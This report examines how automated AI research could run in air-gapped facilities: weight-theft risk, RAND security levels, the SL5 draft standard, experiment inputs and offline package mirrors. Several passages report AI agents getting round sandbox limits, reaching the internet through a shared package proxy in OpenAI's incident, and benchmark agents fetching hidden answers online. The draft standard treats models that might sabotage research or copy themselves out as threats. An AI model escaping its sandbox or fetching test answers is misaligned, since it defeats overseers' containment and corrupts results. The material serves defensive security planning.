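# Air-gapped automated AI research: supplying packages, data and compute without a network connection

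## Air gaps, frontier weights and automated AI research

An air-gapped computer system has no connection, direct or through another machine, to outside networks. Automated AI research is research on AI models in which AI systems propose experiments, write and run the code, and interpret the results, while people set the priorities. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, already do part of their research this way. Some security specialists want this work moved to air-gapped systems because the facilities doing it hold files that the most capable governments would spend heavily to steal. But AI research depends on outside supplies: software packages maintained by volunteers, papers, datasets gathered from the web, and very large computing clusters.

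### What a copy of the weights gives away

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's predictions are good, and their final values hold what the model has learned. *Frontier weights* are the weights of a developer's most capable model, and they are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

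Someone who copies the weights avoids that cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is the plan for how the numbers fit together, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights. Running the model costs an estimated sum of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The developer can't monitor how people use the copy, and nobody can recall it.

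The size of frontier weights helps defenders, because transferring terabytes of data takes time and shows up on a well-monitored network. The techniques that improve AI systems take up far less space. They are held in code, documents and people's heads, and some can be conveyed in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). A facility that automates AI research holds both the weights and these techniques, which is a reason to isolate the whole research network as well as the machines that store the weights.

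### One loop of automated research

An AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools over many steps, might read earlier results and propose testing whether a language model learns arithmetic faster when its training examples run from easy to hard. It writes the training code and an arithmetic test, then starts two training runs on accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI computation. The examples are sorted in one run and shuffled in the other. The agent fixes whatever crashes, compares the scores, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce between two runs with the same setup. It then writes up the result, proposes the next experiment in the write-up, and repeats the process.

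Agents are much further along in some parts of this loop than in others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, divides the work into six phases using a scheme from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI found that its researchers' use of agents had grown in every category since January, notably in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

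OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures running time, not how much the agents got done. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and expects the overall pace of research to lag behind them. It notes, for instance, that researchers ran more experiments in a period when they also had far more computing power.

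Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (17 September 2026) uses another Epoch AI scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

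A Claude-based agent did the rating behind these percentages, cataloguing some 15,000 tasks for the index, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the rating alone, but the exact share deserves little weight.

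Outsiders can check only part of this. *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the evidence on the subject as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The newest source, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, improves on that somewhat, because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had a high degree of access to Anthropic's internal evidence. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways, and METR reports significant uncertainty among its own researchers and Anthropic's.

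The public benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a result with the code and data supplied is a narrower skill than choosing a good new experiment.

For an isolated facility, the number of agents matters as much as their skill. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If a person also had to approve every file coming in through an air gap, that would probably create a second bottleneck.

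### Degrees of isolation

Engineers can cut a research cluster off from the internet to different degrees, and "isolated" can mean several of them. To see how they differ, suppose an agent inside the cluster requests a software package from PyPI, the public index where most Python programmers get their libraries.

The loosest arrangement is a firewall, a device that passes or blocks traffic according to rules. Here the rules let the cluster reach only PyPI and a handful of other approved sites, and the agent downloads packages directly from PyPI. This blocks most of the internet, but the cluster can still send messages out, because each download begins with a request to an outside server.

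A caching proxy gives a cluster with no direct internet connection an *indirect path* to the outside, which is a route through a shared machine that is connected. When an agent requests a package, the proxy fetches it from PyPI and keeps a copy for later requests. The cluster is therefore not isolated, because any request for a package the proxy hasn't stored sends traffic to the internet.

A one-way link, also known as a data diode, is hardware that can physically carry data in only one direction. A computer outside the boundary copies the package index and pushes the copy through the link. The agent then installs its package from an *offline mirror*, a copy of the repository that sits inside the boundary and has no connection to its source. So long as the link points inward and the hardware works as designed, no signal can travel back over it. Data still arrives over a live connection,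 so this is not quite an air gap under the strict definition.

In a full air gap, no cable or radio link crosses the boundary. Someone loads the package index onto a disk, others check the disk, and a courier carries it inside. The internal mirror works as before, but its contents are older if the courier comes only once a week.

The firewall and the caching proxy keep a live outward path through which weights could be stolen, while the inward one-way link and the full air gap remove it. Even a full air gap closes only the network route. RAND lists 38 ways attackers might obtain weights, including digital access to air-gapped networks, signals that leak from equipment, and bribery of staff.

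### The five security levels and the SL5 Standard

The call for complete isolation goes back to that same RAND report. Its authors interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attacker that a system should be able to withstand:

- SL1: amateurs, including hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: professionals who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort.
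- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, which can mount more than 100 of them a year.
- SL5: most of the top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Each level has a list of measures, and complete network isolation of the stored weights first appears at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts agreed much less about the top level than about the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

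RAND also made an exception for production use, meaning weights that serve customers. Customers reach a model over the internet, so the machines that serve them are hard to disconnect. The next document starts from the case of a developer that uses its best model mainly for its own research, and so has far less need of that exception.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turned RAND's top security level into draft requirements. Version 0.1 is dated March 2026 and appeared online in May. A primary use case is an AI lab "approaching fully automated AI R&D". They argue that at this stage a model's economic value comes increasingly from internal research and less from sales to customers. The assumed attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and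 a state's infrastructure.

The draft also counts the AI models themselves as possible threats, since a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. This concern gained some basis in July 2026, when OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The draft describes defences against states as likely to cover much of this risk and leaves measures specific to misaligned AI to later versions.

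The draft's rule for what it calls the SL5 Network is "External network connections are prohibited." This *sealed research network* holds model development, training and internal use, and contains a more tightly isolated *weight enclave* for the frontier weights. The sealed network may span several sites with encrypted links between them, so the air gap here is between the developer's own network and everyone else's.

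The standard is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, and developers are not obliged to follow it. The task force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Security staff from several AI companies contributed, and the acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Thiergart and colleagues note that being listed there does not imply endorsement. The draft is deliberately incomplete and mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

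Tighter security may lead researchers to move their computing power to less restricted models. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments, after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI does not describe those environments as air-gapped, and one week of data doesn't show the long-run effect, but a sealed facility where work is slow would give researchers the same reason to switch.

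### Inbound copies and two-way connections

The draft standard bans connections but provides for bringing in outside material. All external data must first go to a *staging area*, an isolated zone physically separate from the internal systems, and may move inside only after screening. The question is then whether AI systems can carry out research on frontier models inside a network with no outside connection, if everything they need from outside arrives as a copy.

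Each thing that automated research consumes can be classified by whether a copy made beforehand would be enough or the work depends on sending something out and waiting for a reply. A software package needs only an inbound copy. Once the file is inside, agents can install it ten thousand times without revealing anything to the outside world. A query to a commercial model that runs on another company's servers needs a two-way connection, because the model can't produce an answer until it receives the question.

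Some needs fall between the two. When an agent wants a package that nobody thought to bring in, the package can arrive as a copy, but someone outside first has to learn that the agent wants it. That requires a *request path*, a way for people or agents inside to ask for what they lack. Even a handwritten list that a guard carries out once a day takes information outside, and a rival can learn a good deal about the research from the software and papers requested.

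## What automated research needs from outside

Planning a sealed research network starts with a list of everything an experiment uses. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes its experiments in enough detail to make such a list. The study, from Anthropic and its fellows programme, had AI agents look for ways to train faults out of small language models and compared the results with proposals from 28 human researchers. One of the human proposals is a good example because it lists its materials.

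### The inputs of one experiment

The proposal concerns Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights that anyone can download. The model often states a fact correctly when asked plainly, then contradicts it under pressure, such as when the user offers a tip for a welcome answer. The researcher proposed fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small set of examples) so that it gives the same answer under pressure as it does without it.

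The researcher estimates that the whole experiment takes about half an hour on one accelerator. The server needs an operating-system image, a driver that lets other software use the accelerator, and the Python packages that do the training. These packages include code for attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the words before it. Faster versions of that code corrupt the training because they leave out a calculation that Gemma models depend on. The proposal therefore specifies a slower version. An agent that didn't know this would have to learn it from documentation, a bug report or another team's code.

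The training data starts from roughly 1,000 science questions in the public dataset SciQ, plus prompts from two other public collections. Gemma writes every answer in the training set, and a second small model compares the meanings of sentences. The proposal builds on eight strands of earlier work, including a previous test of the central idea on the same Gemma model. Scoring requires three question sets from the public honesty benchmark MASK and a separate deception benchmark that Chen and colleagues kept hidden from the agents. Three tests of general ability check whether the training has damaged the model.

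Some benchmarks in the study also need an AI model to grade free-form answers. Chen and colleagues tested their leading methods further with Petri, an open-source auditing tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to hold the test conversations and to grade them. When an agent does the research in place of a person, the work also depends on the agent's own model, which in this study was Claude Opus 4.8.

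### Four classes of input

Most of these inputs are files that are the same for everyone who requests them, such as SciQ, so an inbound copy is enough. The exceptions are inputs whose content depends on the request, such as a commercial model's answer to a prompt. These inputs are *live by nature*, meaning they require a reply from outside.

The files fall into three classes, depending on whether staff could have foreseen the need before the experiment began and, if so, whether the file changes. A package that nobody thought of is *copied on request*. A finished dataset is foreseeable and doesn't change, so it is *copied once*. A package index is also foreseeable but gains new releases and security fixes every day, so it is *copied on a schedule*.

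| Input | In the Gemma experiment | Can staff foresee it? | Does it need a reply from outside? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators on site | One chip for about half an hour | Yes | No | Brought in once |
| Established datasets | SciQ and two prompt collections | Yes | No | Copied once |
| Established benchmarks | MASK, the hidden benchmark, three ability tests | Yes | No | Copied once |
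| Open models | Gemma-2-2B, the sentence-comparison model | Yes | No | Copied once |
| System images and drivers | Operating system, accelerator driver | Yes | No | Copied on a schedule |
| Common packages | Training library, attention code | Yes | No | Copied on a schedule |
| Papers and reference code | Eight strands of earlier work | Yes, as a stream | No | Copied on a schedule |
| Documentation and bug reports | The warning about attention code | Mostly | No | Copied on a schedule |
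| Items nobody listed | An obscure package, the code behind a new paper | No | No | Copied on request |
| The agent's own model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Not if it runs inside | Copied once |
| Grading models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | Only if another company runs them | Copied once, or live |
| Rivals' hosted models | None | Yes | Yes | Live by nature |
| Outside reviewers, rented accelerators | None | Yes | Yes | Live by nature |

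A lab can sometimes choose which class an input falls into. HarmBench, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues used for another fault, comes with a small grading model that anyone can run locally. To keep scoring within about 30 minutes, they replaced local graders like this one with a stronger model on remote servers, reached through an API. They first checked that it reproduced the original grades. A sealed lab could keep the local grader and accept slower scoring, or use its own model.

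Using live inputs also reveals more to outsiders than requesting files does. For example, a prompt to an outside grading model contains the answers being graded, which may come from an unreleased model.

Accelerators are the only physical input on the list, and agents do worse without them even when only choosing what to try. *AI Research Preference Models (2026)* tested an agent that helps guide an automated research system by running small pilot experiments on a GPU, the most common type of accelerator. When the agent had only an ordinary processor, it performed significantly worse and each pilot took longer.

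### What developers have let research agents reach

In August 2026 OpenAI described its own arrangements in a technical report on a security incident. Each training or evaluation run got its own container, an isolated environment with tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI set the network boundary separately for each workload. It intended some workloads to run without internet access or tools and gave others limited use of a browser or packages. Packages came from internal mirrors, and some workloads could read web content through a centrally controlled cache. The mirrors kept a connection to the outside, so they were not strictly offline.

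Some tasks needed files that nobody had supplied. In May 2026 an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that linked to documents on Google Drive, and another agent's task depended on a protein database file that it couldn't reach. OpenAI says it had not intended to create an impossible task. Agents in this environment looked for ways around the limits, and some eventually reached the internet through shared services. A working request path would have given the agents a permitted way to report a missing file, though it wouldn't have prevented them from reaching the internet.

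OpenAI has since barred high-risk workloads from direct or indirect internet access, except for a cached service that specific workflows need. It lets other research workloads use that service only case by case, including to fetch live pages. So the company at the centre of the incident still judges that some research needs web content, though much less of it needs live pages.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished conference papers and had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on each. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs, the open web, an email account and three outside AI reviewing services. They did all the engineering without human help, including running hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference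 reviewers would, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Lack of access doesn't explain those rejections. The agents dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and answered serious criticism by adding caveats. Neither spent even half of its budget for model use. Although both could use the open web, one agent's paper cited 36 works, compared with 69 in the original, and the other cited 16, compared with 52. The original authors were still impressed with the literature reviews, so the web did help there. The evidence covers two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading.

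The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues could also search the web, but their task was much more tightly defined. Four agents first compiled a survey of earlier methods. Five others then proposed training methods, ran each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and shared their scores. They worked for up to 48 hours on each of ten faults. In all ten cases, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which humans had made proposals, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, although the humans had no chance to revise their ideas.

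Autoresearch, a small open-source project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, needs far less from outside. Fortune (2026) describes its three parts: one file that the agent may edit, one metric to improve, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. The setup installs the packages and downloads the training data once, and the experiments then need nothing new from outside. Each takes about five minutes on a single GPU. Verdent, a software vendor citing VentureBeat, reports that a two-day run of 700 experiments produced 20 improvements, which together cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent that directs the experiments is usually a hosted model, but a frontier developer would run its own inside the boundary.

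In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ran an agent using GLM 5.2, an open model, on their own servers, with one GPU for experiments. They tested it on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, where agents earn medals by matching strong human entrants. A single agent working for 24 hours won medals in 55.7% of attempts on a subset of 14 competitions (95% interval 48.2% to 62.9%). More elaborate setups, such as several agents working in parallel, brought no significant gain. Kaggle competitions come with their data and a clear score, so they are easier to supply than open-ended research.

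Two other commonly cited benchmarks are METR's RE-Bench, where agents and human experts work on seven research-engineering problems under time limits, and PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published papers. Recent scores for both are hard to find, so they provide little evidence about current agents.

The published design closest to a sealed facility is *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Mercor. Agents can search and read a snapshot of the web dated 1 October 2026, but they have no other network access and can't download packages, code, data or models. They work with the tools already in their environment. The 26 engineering tasks take up to 18 hours each, and six are in machine learning. In one, the agent must teach an open model chess tactics. In another, it must extend the length of text that a small model can handle from 8,000 tokens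 to 64,000.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest overall at 54.6%, and GPT-6 Astra was second at 44.2%, on a scale where 0% is the starting solution and 100% is an estimate of what current technology could achieve. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks that agents already did well, which lowers the scores. The scores therefore show that agents can do substantial machine-learning work with a closed toolbox, but not how much it limited them.

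Fable 5.2 also processed an average of 211 million tokens per task. At that volume, an agent probably needs the connection to its own model more than any other. In a sealed research network, that connection stays inside the boundary.

### Does research need the internet?

*Into the Unknown (2026)*, a benchmark of follow-up questions to published papers, gives agents the original paper, data and code, along with unrestricted internet access. It says that looking things up online "is essential to conduct research", which is a reason for the design and not a finding, though many researchers would agree with it. This is an argument against air gaps only if agents need information they don't start with, nobody can foresee which information they will need, and only a live connection can supply it.

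The OpenAI tasks with missing files were impossible without outside information. Chen and colleagues also saw agents rely heavily on published work. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of the proposed methods built on the same earlier approach. The agent's model already contains some of this knowledge, but only up to a certain date, and its coverage of details such as the right attention code for Gemma is patchy.

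Staff only need to predict that agents will want papers, not which ones, and can then copy in thousands. During the sycophancy runs, one agent added two works to the shared survey that the first search had missed, one from October 2025 and one from January 2026. The study appeared in August 2026, so a library updated monthly would probably have held both. Staff can also copy a whole package index, which takes storage but doesn't require them to predict what any single experiment will need.

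Two studies looked at what agents try to fetch when the network is closed. *DoGBench (2026)*, which has agents update software documentation, reviewed 683 runs without internet access, all on tasks where no agent had produced acceptable work. Agents made blocked network requests in 73 of these runs. In 63 of the 73, the agent could have produced a correct answer without the network. Those requests were mostly for things like installing packages or checking formatting, and a local mirror could serve many of them. In the other 10, or 1.5% of all the runs reviewed, the agent sought outside evidence that the task required. That figure may be too low, because an agent that knows it is offline may not try, and it may not apply to AI research, because the tasks were all documentation.

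*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization (2026)* had agents write specialised solvers for SAT, a classic problem in logic. None of them tried to install a package, but the prompt had told them not to use the internet, which weakens this as evidence that they didn't need any.

Both studies cut off network access because it had spoiled earlier results. In an earlier trial of *DoGBench* with web access, 26 of 85 runs retrieved the actual change that the task asked for, along with the finished documentation. In the SAT pilots, the researchers found it "near impossible" to stop agents from bringing in information about the hidden test problems, which were in a public database. If an agent can look up the answer, its result doesn't show whether its method works, so some experiments are more trustworthy without the internet.

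Whether a copy can stand in for live access is the hardest part to test. Chen and colleagues made a direct comparison by rerunning the sycophancy experiment with parts of the setup missing. They scored each version by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score its best method closed:

| Setup | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Web access and literature review | 23.3% |
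| No web access, with a review prepared beforehand | 29.4% |
| No web access and no review | 20.7% |

In these results, agents with a prepared review and no web did best, and the review added nearly nine points. But each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues report that repeated runs of one setup differed by more than the gaps in the table. Closing the web could easily have caused a real loss that these runs would not reveal. Sycophancy is also a well-studied fault, so a review written in advance can cover most of what an agent would need. A newer question would probably be harder for agents without the web, because the useful papers might appear halfway through the project.

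Agents may also need less data than the size of the web suggests. Of the 1,601 methods in the study, 74% used text written by the model being trained. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets, and reached 65% on a Petri alignment score, against 72% for the released model. This work is close to what a sealed facility would do, but it covers ten known faults and not the training of a new model from scratch, which takes far more data.

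Copies can't replace live services, but some of these services have other substitutes. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could send drafts to outside reviewing services and also had an internal reviewer, a second agent that saw only the finished paper. The internal reviewer's criticisms broadly matched those of the human experts. The most lenient outside service recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. A comparison with a rival's hosted model has no such substitute, because only the rival has the weights.

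## Mirroring software packages inside the boundary

Software packages are among the easier inputs to supply as copies. To build an offline mirror, staff choose packages, identify their dependencies, download everything, verify the files, carry them in and publish them on an internal server. They repeat this on a schedule.

### How much to copy

Staff can copy a whole registry, such as PyPI, or only the packages that particular projects depend on. According to piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026), PyPI held 736,344 packages and 8.2 million versions in March 2026, up from 311,063 packages and 2.8 million versions in 2021. PyPI reported that its files totaled 43.6 TB in August 2026, which would fit on a few large hard drives.

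The weekly additions are small by comparison. PyPI received more than 3.9 million new files in 2025, or about 75,000 a week (PyPI, 2025). Since 2021 it has gained an average of 21,000 versions a week, averaging 5.3 MB each, so a weekly update would be roughly 110 GB. The current figure is probably higher, because people created 130,000 new projects in 2025, well above the five-year average.

The main JavaScript registry, npm, has more packages than PyPI. Pinckney and Guha (2023), in *npm-follower*, put the number at over 3 million, and their own archive of more than 35 million versions was growing by about a million a month. Ober (2025), in *The Disconnected Pipeline*, a practitioner's guide to software in secure facilities, estimates npm's size at 25 TB but cites no source. His figure for PyPI is 12 TB, little more than a quarter of its current total, so his npm estimate may be well short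 too. Comparable totals for Linux distributions and for conda-forge, a community repository of scientific software, are harder to find, so staff would have to measure those before buying storage.

Copying a whole registry spares staff from predicting what researchers will want. It also keeps the researchers' choices private, since a request for everything doesn't reveal what any one project needs. With a short approved list, people keep asking for packages that aren't on it. Ober says getting a new library takes 30 seconds at a commercial start-up and can take three to four weeks in a classified facility, where staff review and transfer each one by hand. He doesn't say where these figures come from, but even a delay of a few days would matter for agents that run an experiment in half an hour. The agents could write some small missing libraries themselves, but not a replacement for a major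 framework.

A short list also gives staff less to screen, and they have to screen whatever they bring in because public registries contain malicious packages. Much of what these registries hold is also unfinished or abandoned. More than half of the versions on PyPI have a number beginning with 0, which marks them as not yet stable, and 29% of packages have only ever had one version.

For the research network, copying all of PyPI is probably the better choice, because storage costs little and agents lose time when a package is missing. A short list of packages is probably better for the weight enclave, because the software that stores and runs a model seldom needs an unfamiliar library, and a short list gives an attacker less code to exploit. Copying a whole registry onto a classified network is an established idea. Sonatype's *Tech Spotlight SAGE Whitepaper* lists a mirror of Maven Central,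 the main public repository for Java, as an option for government customers.

Staff can also trim a registry without guessing what researchers will need, by leaving out automatic nightly builds, which few experiments would need. Eight of PyPI's hundred largest projects are nightly builds, mostly of Google's TensorFlow framework, and together they take up 2.0 TB.

The mirror also needs a rule for packages that the public registry deletes. Pinckney and Guha found that over 330,000 package versions disappeared from npm between July 2022 and May 2023. A mirror that never deletes files will keep such versions, which helps anyone repeating an old experiment. But registries also delete packages because they are malicious, so each update should include a list of what the registry has removed and, where possible, why.

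### One training stack

A team that fine-tunes and tests open language models might use the eight packages below, among others. The sizes come from PyPI and cover every version of each package for every operating system.

| Package | What it does | Size of all versions |
|---|---|---|
| torch | PyTorch, the framework that runs the training | 271.4 GB |
| ray | Spreads work across many machines | 101.6 GB |
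| nvidia-cudnn-cu12 | Neural-network routines for Nvidia accelerators | 87.6 GB |
| scipy | Scientific calculations | 82.8 GB |
| numpy | Operations on arrays of numbers | 54.1 GB |
| pyarrow | Reads and writes large datasets | 46.7 GB |
| vllm | Runs trained language models efficiently | 36.7 GB |
| xformers | Faster attention code | 29.1 GB |

Together they take up 710 GB, or 1.6% of PyPI. These packages depend on others, which have dependencies of their own, and Ober puts the number of indirect dependencies in a standard AI environment at over 300. Most are small. The average PyPI project takes up 59 MB, so 300 average ones would add about 18 GB, and popular ones somewhat more. The full history of the stack would then take up around a terabyte.

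A single experiment needs only one version of each package, for one operating system. Engineers often ship these packages as a *container image*, a file that bundles a program with the libraries and operating-system parts it needs. Ober puts the size of an AI container image at 10 to 20 GB.

Assuming each of the 300 packages releases a new version every two months, about 35 will change in a typical week. If the packages were all the same size, those changes would make up a little under 2 GB of a 15 GB image. A new release of PyTorch would add much more, but even replacing the whole image every week would mean moving no more than 20 GB. If a person has to approve each file, the number of files is likely to be a bigger problem than their size.

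### From download to refresh

Once staff have settled the scope, a program called a resolver works out the dependencies. For example, the transformers library, which many researchers use to load published models, depends on a package called requests, which depends on four more, including one that lists trusted website certificates. The resolver looks for versions that satisfy every package's requirements at once and records them in a *lockfile*. It has to run outside the boundary, where it can access the full index.

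It also has to choose files that work on the machines inside. Many Python packages come precompiled for one operating system and processor type. Ober warns that if the download machine runs Windows and the cluster runs Linux, the default download may fetch Windows files that the cluster can't use.

Iron Bank, the US Department of Defense's repository of container images, publishes a guide called *Hardening a Python Application*. Developers following it run the download script inside the same Python image that the finished application will use. The script reads a list of packages, fetches the matching files from PyPI and writes a manifest. Each entry in an Iron Bank manifest gives a file's web address, name and *hash*, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing even one byte of the file changes the hash.

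A second tool downloads everything in the manifest and checks the hashes. Staff should check them again inside the boundary, in case the disk corrupted a file or someone swapped one. Checking hashes won't detect a swap if someone replaced both the file and its entry in the manifest. A digital signature helps, because only the holder of the publisher's private key can produce a valid one. A harmful package can still pass both checks, because they only test where a file came from and whether it has changed.

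After the files cross the boundary, staff load them onto an internal server laid out like the public package index. One setting on each machine directs the normal install command to that server, so agents can install packages as they would outside. Ober advises turning off the server software's attempts to contact the internet, because the software can otherwise hang while waiting for a reply.

It makes sense to test the installation outside the boundary first, with the network switched off. Red Hat (2026) builds images for its OpenShift AI platform this way. A tool downloads every package in advance, and the build installs only from those copies. The same lockfile produces the same set of packages even if the public servers have since changed. An agent that repeats a training run a month later with identical software can then rule out a library update as the cause of a different score.

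### Offline mirrors and caching proxies

The same command installs a package from an offline mirror or a caching proxy, so an agent may not notice which it is using until it requests a package that isn't stored there. The mirror then returns an error, while the proxy fetches the package over its outside connection.

A package service's outside connection is a risk even when its only purpose is to fetch packages. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents reached the internet through an internal package service that had its own outside connection. The service, which OpenAI has described as a "proxy and cache for package registries", was meant to let agents install what they needed with less direct access to the internet and fewer interruptions. An offline mirror could have supplied any package it already held, and an agent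 that took control of it would have had no outside connection to use.

OpenAI has since redesigned its research network on the assumption that an attacker or an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine. High-risk workloads may not access the internet directly or indirectly, and two independent layers of controls now enforce this, one around each sandbox (the isolated environment where an agent's code runs) and one across the cluster. Other controls prevent a workload from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that workloads can still reach. In late August it said that some research was slowly resuming under the new controls and that other workloads needed further upgrades.

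This design is much stricter than the old one, but it isn't an air gap. The cached service that OpenAI still allows for specific workflows gets its content from the internet, sometimes by fetching live pages. Research clusters can also send traffic to a small set of approved destinations. OpenAI aims for "minimal, if any, paths outward" even if someone takes over an entire cluster. Achieving that depends on firewalls, gateways and monitoring continuing to work against a capable attacker, whereas a full air gap has no network path for them to guard.

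A facility can keep most of the convenience of a proxy by splitting it in two. In Ober's design, a connected repository server outside collects packages, and a disconnected one inside serves them. Files move between the two on disks or over a one-way link. Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain*, a sponsored article from a company that sells such software, makes the same distinction between a connected package proxy and a properly disconnected environment. The drawback is that anyone who needs a missing package has to use the request path and wait for the next delivery.

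### Practice in defence and national laboratories

Platform One, the US Air Force's software organisation, runs Iron Bank, a collection of container images, and publishes its procedures. Iron Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the collection at over 1,000 images, from commercial vendors and open-source projects. The images are "hardened", which includes removing software that the program doesn't need. Each image comes with a signature and a *software bill of materials*, a list of its components.

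Iron Bank rebuilds its images every 24 hours with updated operating-system packages. Its *Overview* says that it currently checks for new problems every 12 hours, and that contributors must submit an update by the day it is publicly released. Some of the hardening still takes substantial manual effort, even though the collection is hundreds of times smaller than PyPI.

Iron Bank's *Dockerfile Requirements* bans internet calls in the instructions and scripts that build an image. Reviewers reject a script that contains a common download command, even if that part of the script never runs. Developers instead declare the outside files they need, and the system fetches and checks them before the build starts.

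Iron Bank calls the resulting build environment "offline", but according to Platform One's *Understanding the Pipeline*, builds can still install packages through proxies for PyPI, npm and the equivalent Go and Ruby services. A build fails if it tries to reach anything else on the internet. Developers once had to list and stage every Python package by hand, but the PyPI proxy now lets most of them install packages as they would on their own computers. Iron Bank assembles publicly available software, so a connected proxy may be an acceptable risk there. A network that holds frontier weights would do better with listing and staging packages by hand, the method Iron Bank still uses for packages from other sources.

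Iron Bank is on the connected side of the gap. It operates only at Impact Level 2, a US defence category for public and other low-sensitivity information, and is working on access at two higher levels. Separately, Platform One's *Glossary of Terms* mentions a team that sets up software pipelines on SIPR and JWICS, the American military and intelligence networks for secret and top-secret material. If deliveries to such a network are infrequent, its copy of an image could be weeks old even when Iron Bank has just rebuilt that image.

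Zarf, an open-source tool, packs the parts of an application into one compressed file, which staff can carry across the boundary and install without a connection. It can also generate the bill of materials and check signatures. Zarf works with Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines. Kubernetes normally downloads container images from a registry, which an empty, disconnected cluster doesn't have. A special Zarf package, installed first, supplies an internal registry and a server for source code.

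*Air-gapped Kubernetes deployments*, a blog post, traces Zarf to a problem on US Navy submarines. When storage failed mid-mission, sailors who knew Linux but not Kubernetes had to set up the cluster again, with no internet and no specialist to call. OpenSSF's *DevSecOps for airgap* describes Zarf as suitable for systems that are permanently offline or connect occasionally.

Zarf has no fixed update interval, since its users decide when to build and deliver a new package. It suits software whose contents are fixed in advance, such as the service that runs an agent's own model. Agents that try out unfamiliar libraries also need a mirror from which they can install individual packages.

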